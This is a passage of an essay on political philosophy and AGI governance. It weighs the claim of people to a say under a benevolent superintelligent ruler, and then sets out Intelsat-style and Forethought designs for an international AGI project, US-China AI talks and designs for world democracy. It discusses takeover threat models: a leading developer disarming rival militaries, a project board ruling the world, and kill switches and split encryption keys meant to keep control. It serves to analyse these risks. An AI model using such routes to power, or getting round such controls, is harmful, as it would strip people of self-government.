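Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks people are owed a say even under a good ruler. He draws on the Romans' idea that a slave is still a slave even if a kind master lets him do whatever he wants. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he reaches this view by correcting two earlier views.

Thomas Hobbes thought people were unfree only when something stopped them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. He concluded that people are free only if every door is open to them, including those they don't want to use. Philip Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. He argues that people in this position are still unfree, because they can go where they like only with the doorkeeper's permission.

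Pettit also uses Mary Wollstonecraft's description of wives who had to charm the husbands who legally controlled them. As IEET's *Freedom* explains, a wife who charmed her husband well enough might never face interference, but Pettit doesn't think this would make her free. Her husband would still dominate her, which for Pettit means having the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will. The benevolent ruler has this power over everyone, so she dominates them even if she never uses it.

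People can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that someone who learns of another person's power over them only after it has ended was still less free while it lasted. If a company's chief executive had secretly made every army's robots loyal to him, he would dominate the citizens of countries that looked like healthy democracies.

Pettit wants people's basic liberties protected, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house, but he doesn't ask for protection against every kind of influence. Under what he calls the eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

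Arneson argues that Pettit's definition of domination and his eyeball test can give opposite results. In his example, a troll living under a bridge could stop anyone from crossing, but everybody knows that it never will. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the travellers. But they pass the eyeball test, because they have no reason to fear the troll, and it might feel insulted if they bowed.

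A defender of Pettit could reply that the travellers' safety depends entirely on the troll's character, and they could do nothing if it changed its mind. A benevolent ruler could protect her subjects more firmly by making her superintelligence permanently refuse any order, including her own, to restrict basic liberties. She would then lose the power to interfere with those liberties at will. But if nobody else could change her rules, her subjects would still live under decisions she had made for them. Pettit's remedy is a democracy in which citizens share control of the government and can contest what it does.

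### Standing beneath someone

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that Pettit's idea of domination mixes two separate complaints, one about lacking protection from interference and the other about being someone's inferior. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives an example that separates them. In it, a law punishes assaults on white people more harshly than assaults on Black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Both groups are equally safe, but the law still marks Black people as inferior.

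In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person. One person can stand above another by having more power or authority, or by receiving more regard without deserving it. Some of these differences are tolerable because people can leave the relationship, or because they have an equal say in the laws that govern it. An employee, for example, can resign and vote for laws that limit employers. The benevolent ruler's subjects can't leave or outvote her, so she stands above all of them.

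Pettit and Kolodny might disagree about a ruler who was embarrassed by her power and never used it. Pettit reads Kolodny as saying that a difference in power makes someone inferior only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it. On that view, this ruler might not make anyone inferior, but Pettit would say that she still dominated people. The ruler in the example uses her power to govern the whole world, so both would object to her.

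Arneson replies that a ruler could use her power to make everyone else equal, while a democracy can preserve a hierarchy. His example is Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, which had a very stable Protestant majority. Such a majority could pass laws that subordinated Catholics in many ways without taking away their votes or free speech. A society with one superior and no other ranks might be closer to equality than that. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further and argues that unequal political power is at best contingently connected to social inequality.

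Kolodny could answer that each person has their own claim against being an inferior, so a ruler can't justify standing above everyone by pointing to the hierarchies she has abolished. Arneson acknowledges that Kolodny wouldn't enslave one person to save two others from slavery. The ruler's excuse would also no longer apply once she had ended the old hierarchies, because she could then hold elections, unless democracy would bring those hierarchies back.

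A harder problem for Kolodny is that people can be equals without having any say. If a lottery that nobody could influence picked the laws, nobody would stand above anyone else. Arneson notes that Kolodny's ideal allows this. Kolodny's argument requires only that if anyone has a say, everyone should have an equal one, so he needs some other reason, such as better results, to prefer elections to the lottery.

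### Equality that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Christiano of *Moral public goods*) gives a different reason for voting in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally, so a just society has to advance them equally. But people disagree about what this involves, and their judgements are fallible and tend to favour their own interests and reflect their own experience.

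If one person imposes her view of equal treatment, everyone else has to take her word for it that she is treating them as equals. Someone who thinks she has misunderstood their interests can see that only her judgement counts. People can recognise an equal vote as equal treatment even when they think the result is wrong. A benevolent ruler might divide hospitals, land and galaxies perfectly fairly, but she couldn't publicly assure her subjects in this way that they were her equals.

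One objection is that people also disagree about democracy. If people should vote when they disagree about hospitals, they seem to need another procedure when they disagree about voting, and so on without end. Thomas Christiano answers that people who reject an equal say are asking everyone else to defer to someone's judgement, so they have already given up on treating others publicly as equals. This answer won't persuade Arneson, who doubts that equal treatment requires equal power. He would say that the ruler respects people by securing what they are due.

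Thomas Christiano's principle also limits what a majority may do. A majority that takes away a minority's vote or basic liberties no longer publicly treats the minority's members as equals, so its decisions lose their authority. This gives him a better answer to the Northern Ireland example than a defence of majority rule alone would.

In a doctoral thesis, Zsolt Kapelner argues that democracy is valuable for its own sake because citizens who rule together establish justice for one another, rather than only living under just laws. The benevolent ruler's subjects could still be kind to their neighbours, but they would have no part in making their society just. Kapelner argues that neither equality nor autonomy gives a strong enough reason to value democracy for its own sake.

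### How the ruler came to power

These arguments apply whether the ruler seized power by force or everyone alive voted to make her ruler for life. Pettit and Kolodny would object in both cases, because people who gave up their power freely would still be under her control. Their children would also be under her control, without ever having agreed to it.

Other people might object only if the ruler had seized power. Under Forethought's definition of viatopia, an outcome includes a society's whole history, so they could hold that no future that began with a seizure of power would be near-best.

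Saying that the seizure of power rules out a near-best future is a stronger claim than saying it was wrong. Suppose the best possible history is worth 100. If the seizure takes away 10 and everything afterwards goes perfectly, the history is still worth 90. To rule out a near-best future, the seizure would have to take away about half the value of everything that followed, perhaps over billions of years. Someone who adds up the good and bad in each year would find this hard to accept, though someone who thinks that people can't rightly enjoy what a usurper gives them might not.

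Counting the whole history also narrows the gap between Arneson and his opponents. His theory doesn't specify which results matter, so an instrumentalist could count domination or a violent seizure of power among the bad ones. They would still disagree about whether it is acceptable to dominate people now to prevent more domination later.

### Who would have a right to a say

If people have a right to a say, someone has to decide which people have it. A vote can't settle this, because it would first have to be clear who could vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem.

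One answer is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini explains why some philosophers extend it to everyone whom the law coerces. A state might refuse to recognise refugees as its legal subjects and still use force against them. The original principle would give them no say, because the state hadn't given them legal duties.

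But decisions can do great harm without coercing anyone. Valentini gives the example of a state that allows nuclear power stations near its border. This decision doesn't coerce the people on the other side, but it may change their lives far more than a law that makes drivers wear seat belts. The all-affected principle would give them a say because the decision affects their interests.

Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, he includes everyone whom any possible option could affect. If a country votes against sharing its wealth from space, for example, foreigners are no worse off than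 before, but they still count as affected because they would have gained if the vote had gone the other way. Since almost any proposal could come up, almost anyone could be affected.

That can seem absurd. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a woman with four suitors. Her choice affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. Defenders of the principle can restrict it to public decisions, or to people whose interests are seriously at stake. They can also give people votes in proportion to how much they have at stake. If 1,000 people live beside a proposed power station and each has 100 times as much at stake as each of 100,000 people further away, the two groups would have equal voting power.

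The choice of principle makes no difference under a world ruler, because she coerces and affects everyone. The choice matters more if one country holds nearly all the world's power. Foreigners who obey its orders under threat of force would have a claim to a say under either principle, but those who merely become poorer because its companies outcompete theirs would have one only under the all-affected principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* gives a present-day example. Countries outside the World Trade Organization don't have to follow its rules, but the tariffs it regulates still affect them.

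### One vote in ten billion

If everyone on Earth had a vote, each person's say would be tiny. A single vote changes the result of a yes-or-no referendum only if the other votes are tied. If n other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance of a tie is about

√(2 / (πn))

If ten billion voters were each equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that a single vote would decide the outcome would be about 1 in 125,000. If each were 51% likely to vote yes, the chance would be practically zero. A more realistic assumption is that nobody knows how popular the proposal is. If any level of support between 45% and 55% is equally likely, the chance is about 10 divided by the number of voters, or one in a billion.

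Even a tiny chance of casting the deciding vote can be valuable to someone who cares about other people. If the better option would give $1,000 to each of 10 billion people, a deciding vote for it would be worth $10 trillion to humanity. A one-in-a-billion chance of casting that vote would then be worth $10,000 to humanity, but only a ten-thousandth of a cent to the voter.

One vote gives a person almost no control over the laws they live under. People could have more influence under a benevolent ruler. If she read everyone's letters and changed a law in response to one in every million, each letter would be a thousand times as likely to change the law as a vote with a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding a referendum. The case for voting therefore can't rest on how much influence each person gets. Pettit would point out that a letter works only if the ruler wants it to, and Kolodny would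 object that the ruler has a power the letter writers lack.

Pettit's and Kolodny's arguments call for different distributions of power. Pettit mainly wants people to have no master. He would allow some people to be much richer or stronger than others, provided that laws and social norms stop them from interfering in other people's basic liberties. Kolodny also objects to one person having more power than another, even when neither has any power over the other. If 1,000 people governed the world and kept one another in check, perhaps none of them could interfere with an outsider at will. Pettit would then ask whether they could act together as a single master. For Kolodny, each of the 1,000 would stand above everyone who had no chance to join them.

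Elected governments have a version of the same problem. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy? (2018)* argues that equality favours them over oligarchy and hereditary monarchy, but that officials' wide discretion between elections is still troubling. Kolodny answers that officials should do what voters could have predicted when electing them, or what the officials expect voters to approve at the next election. Officials would still have more power than other citizens, but would use it to carry out decisions that everyone had an equal opportunity to influence.

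Even equal votes may not be enough. If 60% of the world always voted as a bloc, the other 40% would never win. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposes that people who lose a decision should be able to see the loss as tough luck, and not as the work of a will opposed to them. A permanent minority couldn't see its defeats that way, so it would need protection that the majority couldn't vote away, or the power to decide some matters for itself.

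## Sharing power among a few states or many communities

A group that is always outvoted could protect itself with an army, a veto or a territory of its own. Great powers use armies to deter one another. States that build advanced AI together could each have a veto over how the others use it. Or the world could divide into many self-governing communities.

### Great powers that check one another

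In a balance of power, no state can conquer the rest because the others, alone or together, are strong enough to stop it. The arrangement protects only the states strong enough to take part. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by dividing up Poland until none was left.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a balance can fail when one state is rising fast. In a simple version of his argument, two equally strong states each have 50 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and the winner would take the other 80. Each state has a 50% chance of winning, so it would get 40 units on average from a war, less than the 50 it keeps in peace.

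Now suppose that AI will soon raise one state's chance of winning to 90%. That state could then expect 72 from a war (0.9 × 80), so it would accept no less in a settlement, leaving its rival at most 28. The rival does better to attack now, while it can still expect 40. Both would prefer keeping 50 each to a war now, but the rising state cannot commit to that split once it is stronger. If its future chance of winning is q, its rival can keep at most 100 − 80q by waiting, which is less than 40 when q is above 75%. A shift to only 60% would let the rival keep up to 52, giving it much less reason to attack.

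AI could cause a large shift in power between two countries even if one stayed the same number of months behind the other. If AI research sped up so that five years of progress at today's pace took one year, a country six months behind would lack two and a half years of that progress, instead of half a year.

States of unequal strength can still deter each other if each could retaliate after a surprise attack, as nuclear submarines have allowed. But MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, think the first developer of superintelligence could plausibly disarm every other military without bloodshed, though they call this speculative. Other states might prevent this by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make computer chips, until the leader shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI). They would have to act early, because both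 tactics would stop working once the leader could disarm them and make its own chips. But sharing the weights would also give more governments an AI that could invent weapons.

### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held the first dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments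 also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI always under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that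 neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The agreement could be hard to keep, because a military that lets machines decide may act faster than one that waits for people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions humans must make. A commander who approved every recommendation within seconds might satisfy the agreement without exercising much judgement.

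A channel for incidents could stop an accident from starting a war, and so could sharing good ways to test advanced models, another of the dialogue's aims that Bessent listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But neither would slow a shift in power, and the two countries are still competing for power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told reporters that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

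### The Intelsat model

Allies of the United States could join it in building AGI instead of balancing against it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes learning from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It chose to share because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the system.

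Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1%, and the interim agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as launches, contracts or the budget, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but couldn't block them if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States.

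In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate the terms, and new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share of votes at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that it would share one that could make it impossible to resist. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so the United States did not have to share its most sensitive ones. But American allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite network, but their technology wasn't good enough. Today a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most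 advanced chips.

### A design for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a plan, including a draft treaty. The project's founders would be the United States, four allies it already shares intelligence with, and four countries essential for making chips. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its role in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join later.

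| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which get no vote. A simple majority settles ordinary matters, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions include what rules the AI follows, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders can block them.

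The founders' veto matters because a two-thirds vote might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of those, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. If the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States could then make every major decision alone under the draft treaty, which mentions the two-thirds vote but not the veto.

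An American government might also ignore the votes and seize the data centres once the AI worked. To prevent this, Forethought would put half of the computing power abroad and give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. But the project would have to decrypt the weights to run the AI, and whoever controlled the computers it ran on might be able to copy the weights.

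Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they didn't attack its members or train very large models without permission. They would receive cheap but restricted access to the AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

### How the project could become a world government

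The promise about sovereignty matters because the project might end up governing everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the project's board would probably have final authority over its AI. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, that AI might be able to do nearly all economic work, raise an army and stop anyone from building a rival. Unless other states acted quickly, the board could then decide what happened to the world. It might choose to give power back, but nobody could make it.

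They think a private company is less likely to reach this position, because its government starts out far stronger and could take over the company. A coalition is more likely to reach it than a single state, because the coalition would have more force and fewer rivals, and its members would include the states that could have restrained a lone leader by withholding chips.

MacAskill and Hadshar also put rough numbers on the argument that several democracies are unlikely to turn authoritarian together. They suppose that the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If creating an autocracy required the leaders of four democracies to agree, the chance that all four had such impulses would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

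That calculation assumes that every member has to agree. Under Forethought's plan, an authoritarian American president would need the support of five of the other eight founders for a major decision. If each founder's leader had an independent 20% chance of being authoritarian, the chance of both such a president and enough authoritarian partners would be about 0.2%. But the president would need no partners for decisions that take a simple majority, so the risk for those decisions would still be 20%. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as major.

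The members' politics might not be independent either. One reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. A political movement could therefore try to win power in several member states at once. If there were a 5% chance of one authoritarian movement capturing them all, the overall risk would be at least 5%, whatever the voting rules. Another reader objected that elected officials in democracies have never before been able to seize so much power so quickly, and would rather train AI on many small computers with many owners.

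### Speed, secrecy and unequal shares

A project with nine founders could be slow. Forethought acknowledges that bureaucracy might let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent decisions about safety. But it hopes pooled resources would give the project enough of a lead to pause for months at a time. It proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Runs that large would probably bring AGI sooner, and the extra lead would make people safer only if members used it to slow down later.

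More members also means more places from which secrets can leak. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that stopping the technology from spreading might be impossible, and that this alone could be reason enough to reject the proposal. If each of nine countries had an independent 5% yearly chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one in a year would be 37%. Splitting the encrypted weights would protect the stored copy, but not the research methods that scientists know.

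The shares are also very unequal. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, New Zealand would get about 1.9%. India, with more than 250 times as many people, would get about 0.9% from the 10% for countries in good standing. India could buy more, but New Zealand would also have a founder's vote on major decisions. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

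MacAskill and Hadshar argue that including everyone would add relatively little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. However, nine governments would cast the founders' votes, so a view held by a minority in each of the nine countries might have no government to represent it. The people left out also belong to religions and cultures with few members in the founding states.

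They would fix each country's votes in advance. Otherwise, countries could use AI to multiply their populations with digital citizens or artificial wombs, and whichever grew fastest could take over. But fixed votes might become badly out of proportion as populations changed, so they want the arrangement to be temporary. The draft treaty calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's renegotiation worked while the United States still needed partners, but after AGI the country might not need any.

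### Many self-governing communities

Even a fair coalition would make some decisions that part of the world hated. With many self-governing communities, people who disagreed could live under different laws.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks readers to imagine creating any world they like, on the condition that everyone in it can leave and create another. If someone made themselves emperor, their subjects would soon leave. A world would last only if its inhabitants couldn't find a better one whose members would accept them.

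Communities would therefore have to compete for members. Suppose ten people produce 100 units together, and nine of them could produce 88 without the tenth. The nine would give the tenth person up to 12 units to stay. If other communities would gain about as much from that person, their offers would push the person's income close to 12. But people who add nothing to any community would have no such bargaining power, and most people might be in that position once machines can do all the work.

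Nozick's framework lets communities be as strict as they like, provided that members can leave. One could ban private property and another could require daily prayer. Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar arrangement in which like-minded groups settle a newly discovered chain of islands and write their own laws. He adds a central government that stops the islands from invading or polluting one another and makes sure children know about other islands and can move to them.

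Forethought's essay on viatopia describes MacAskill's version, a "morally exploratory world", in which the best societies would win out over time because people would choose to live in them. This is doubtful if communities can grow in other ways. A community that created a billion digital minds would outgrow one that attracted a million migrants. It could also design those minds to love living there, so the fact that nobody left wouldn't show that life there was good.

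### Who guarantees the right to leave

A right to leave is worth little to someone who has no money, no destination or no means of travel. In space, distance alone could trap people, since even the nearest star is more than four light years from the Sun. A digital mind could travel as a signal, but only if whoever ran its computer agreed to send it. The operator could also keep a copy, and then only one version would be free.

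Nozick saw that people might also leave a community while still in debt to it. Suppose a community pays for someone's education in return for a promise to work there afterwards. If the debt can keep that person from leaving, a harsh community could trap its members by charging them more than they could repay. But if people can leave without repaying, communities will be less willing to pay for education. An outside court would have to decide which debts were fair, and would need the power to bring people out when a community ignored its rulings.

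Children are harder to protect because they haven't chosen their community and may not know that others exist. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade for religious reasons. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the court should also ask what the children wanted. A child who stops school at 14 can still legally leave the community later, but may find it much harder to earn a living elsewhere. Requiring every community to teach children about the alternatives would help, though somebody would have to set the lessons and check that teachers gave them.

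People who create digital minds could have more control over them than parents have over children. Thousands of minds might suffer inside a building that looked like any other data centre. Stopping this would require inspectors who could examine what the computers were running, and rules about which programs counted as minds. Some communities would consider inspections an attack on their independence, and inspectors could abuse their access to everyone's computers.

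### Dividing space

Communities would also need a way to divide territory and resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it leaves open who owns what people extract from them. A 2015 American law allows US citizens to own the resources they extract from asteroids.

The simplest rule gives each place to whoever reaches it first. This rewards a head start in the solar system and fast probes further out. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy almost 26,000 years before one that left at the same time and travelled at 98%. Rivals would therefore keep spending more to go slightly faster.

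The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how wasteful this could be. If each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, n identical contestants competing for a prize worth V will each spend

V × (n − 1) / n²

With ten groups and a galaxy worth 100, each group spends 9. Together they spend 90 to decide who gets something worth 100.

Giving everyone an equal share of the stars would avoid the race. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for each person alive. But stars differ in value, and people born after the division would get nothing unless someone kept a reserve for them. Poor people might also sell their stars cheaply before anyone knew what they were worth. If digital minds counted too, someone could make a thousand copies of themselves just before the division and collect a thousand extra shares.

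An auction for money would give resources to the people willing to pay the most, but it would favour whoever was rich at the time. Dividing the proceeds equally among everyone would compensate people who were outbid. Another option is to give everyone an equal budget. In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined castaways on an island who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. When the auction ends, nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own, because they could have bought those things instead. Under this system, someone who wanted a remote nebula that nobody else did could get it cheaply and have plenty left to bid on other things.

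All of these methods depend on a common authority. First claims need a registry to settle who arrived first, equal shares need a list of who is entitled to one, and an auction needs an auctioneer. Each also needs a force that can remove an owner who takes a neighbour's stars. Forethought's draft treaty promises outside countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", but it doesn't explain how to work out that share or what those countries could do if they never received it.

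### Who stops an attack

Communities could try to defend themselves through alliances instead of a common government. But each would be tempted to let the others pay for defence, as with other shared goods. An alliance would also need a way to decide who had started a war. And like Herd's guardians, an alliance that could defeat any aggressor could probably rule everyone else.

Nozick expected something like this to happen even if nobody planned it. Earlier in the same book, he imagines people without a government who pay rival agencies to protect them. When two agencies' clients have a dispute, the agencies may fight, and the clients of the one that keeps losing will switch to the winner. Or the agencies may fight to a draw and agree on a court to settle future disputes. Either way, he argues, people in the same area end up under one system of enforcement, which he considers very close to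 a state.

Interstellar distances might allow several such systems to survive, if defending a star system were much easier than attacking it. Each could still tyrannize the people inside it, and none could rescue a prisoner from another without winning a war. If attack were easier, the communities would need a common force stronger than any of them. They could limit it to stopping attacks, protecting people who wanted to leave and enforcing property claims, and each community could supply only a small part of it. But the communities would have different laws because they disagreed about how to live, and they would still have to agree on when to use that force.

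## How a world electorate could decide

Communities that share a force would still have to agree on when to use it. They would also need common rules for weapons, AI and space, because one breach could harm everyone. A world electorate could make these rules, but people would first have to settle what body to elect, what it could decide and how much each vote would count.

### Designs for a world democracy

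After the atomic bombings of 1945, Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle disputes between nations in court and have sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control its members' armaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Soviet leaders saw such plans as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world. They also condemned a proposal by the American Clarence Streit that democracies unite first and let other countries join once those countries had free elections and protected individual liberty.

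In a world federation, voters would elect a parliament, courts would apply a constitution, and a central force could make states obey. Most modern proposals add subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle an issue should decide it. The European Union, for example, sets trade policy jointly but leaves education to its members. A world parliament could likewise ban a weapon but have no say over what schools teach.

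In the 1990s, the political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi proposed a looser system called cosmopolitan democracy. They argue that many decisions that shape people's lives are now made above the level of the state, so elections should be held there too. Held's long-term plans include a global parliament, an international criminal court, the demilitarisation of states and a guaranteed annual income for everyone. States would survive, and no level of government would have final authority over everything.

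William Scheuerman, another political theorist, thinks some of these proposals recreate the main features of a state, though their supporters don't admit it. Powerful countries could ignore a global parliament's laws unless it had enough force to overcome any one of those countries, which a federal world state would also need.

A third design replaces elections with a lottery. A random sample of the world's people would hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on it. The political scientist Robert Dahl and others have raised the problem that world politics is too complicated for voters to follow when each vote has almost no effect. A lottery would help because a member of an assembly of 1,000 would have a much better reason to study the question than one voter among billions. Within countries, parties and professional politicians deal with much of this complexity for voters, and Valentini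 sees no reason why global parties couldn't do the same.

The assembly would have to be fairly large. If 1% of the world's people belonged to a particular religion, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them, while an assembly of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. An assembly of 101 would also sometimes reject a proposal that 55% of people would support after discussing it, while one of 1,001 almost never would. Even the larger assembly would be much easier to bribe or threaten than an electorate of billions.

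### Too strong or too weak

Immanuel Kant gave the classic objection to world government in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a world government would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed what was good in people before collapsing into anarchy. John Rawls followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom.

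Kant opposed a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs all the others. His ideal was a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he recommended a voluntary league of republics because he thought a world republic wasn't achievable in his time.

His worry about distance also assumes human officials, who are hard to supervise from far away. AI could apply the same law everywhere on Earth. That would make a slide into anarchy less likely but a despotism easier to maintain.

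The strength of Rawls's objection about civil strife depends on how much people in a democracy must agree on. Valentini argues that they need to agree only on some fundamental principles, and that people who agreed about everything would hardly need to vote. She points to Canada and India, which have remained federal democracies despite deep differences in language and religion. India has about a sixth of the world's population. Koenig-Archibugi's model predicted that a democratic world state would be about as durable as the average national democracy, which also counts against Rawls.

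The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only if they keep their distance from everyone else, and that a global state wouldn't let them. Subsidiarity would partly protect them. But if a world government required every community to teach its children about other ways of life, so that they could choose to leave, it would be doing what Walzer fears.

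### Whether there is a global people

Critics also say that global democracy requires a global demos, a people who can govern themselves together. They first used this argument against the European Union. Valentini finds four claims behind it and accepts only one.

One objection to a global vote is that no decisions apply to everyone. One reply is that border controls restrict where everyone in the world may go, and that trade, finance and climate change affect nearly everyone.

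She accepts that people don't yet trust one another enough for a global democracy to work. She imagines a world climate organisation voting to hold polluters responsible, which would oblige the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is hard to imagine today, and it is even harder to imagine the United States complying.

Citizens of large countries already vote alongside millions of strangers, which casts doubt on some people's claim that human solidarity is too limited for a global people ever to form. Valentini suggests that an unemployed Spaniard may feel more solidarity with an unemployed American than with a rich Spanish banker.

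The last claim is that forming a single world people would do too much harm, because people may unite in this way only by struggling against a common ruler. In that case, the world would need a global tyrant before it could have a global democracy. Valentini answers that a shared danger could also unite people, and she cites Daniel Deudney's argument that communities have regularly formed a common government when violence threatened them all.

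Even the claim she accepts matters a lot if AI advances quickly, because trust between peoples might take generations to grow, while decisions about superintelligence and space might have to be made within years. Valentini recommends strengthening international law first, but a country with a decisive lead might not wait for that.

### Whether a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. He defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which wouldn't require a single leader or the end of national armies. He thinks that states, like individuals, want others to recognise them as equals and will fight if others refuse. As destructive weapons spread, even a small state or a terrorist group can hurt a great power, so he expects great powers will eventually find it safer to accept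 a common law than to defend their privileges.

Valentini calls such predictions conjectural because they depend on disputed ideas about where history is heading. Wendt used Deudney's earlier work on nuclear weapons, but Deudney now rejects a top-down world state and prefers a system in which states restrain one another.

Wendt's argument also requires the weak to remain dangerous to the strong. Cheap weapons designed by AI might keep them dangerous. But if the first country with superintelligence could disarm everyone else, which MacAskill and Hadshar think is plausible, it would have no need to recognise anyone as an equal.

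In his article for Democracy Without Borders, Koenig-Archibugi rules out conquest as a way to create a world state because nine countries have nuclear weapons and the world has 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries on active duty. He thinks a world state could come only from governments agreeing to pool their sovereignty, as the American states did in the eighteenth century and the Australian colonies in the nineteenth. Governments all over the world would have to be willing at about the same time, which he admits is unlikely. His case against conquest is strong today, but it would fail if one country could neutralise the other countries' nuclear weapons and forces.

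### How much each country's vote should count

Suppose a world council includes a country of 1.4 billion people and another of 1 million. The larger country would have 1,400 times as many votes as the smaller one if votes were proportional to population, but the same number if each country had one vote.

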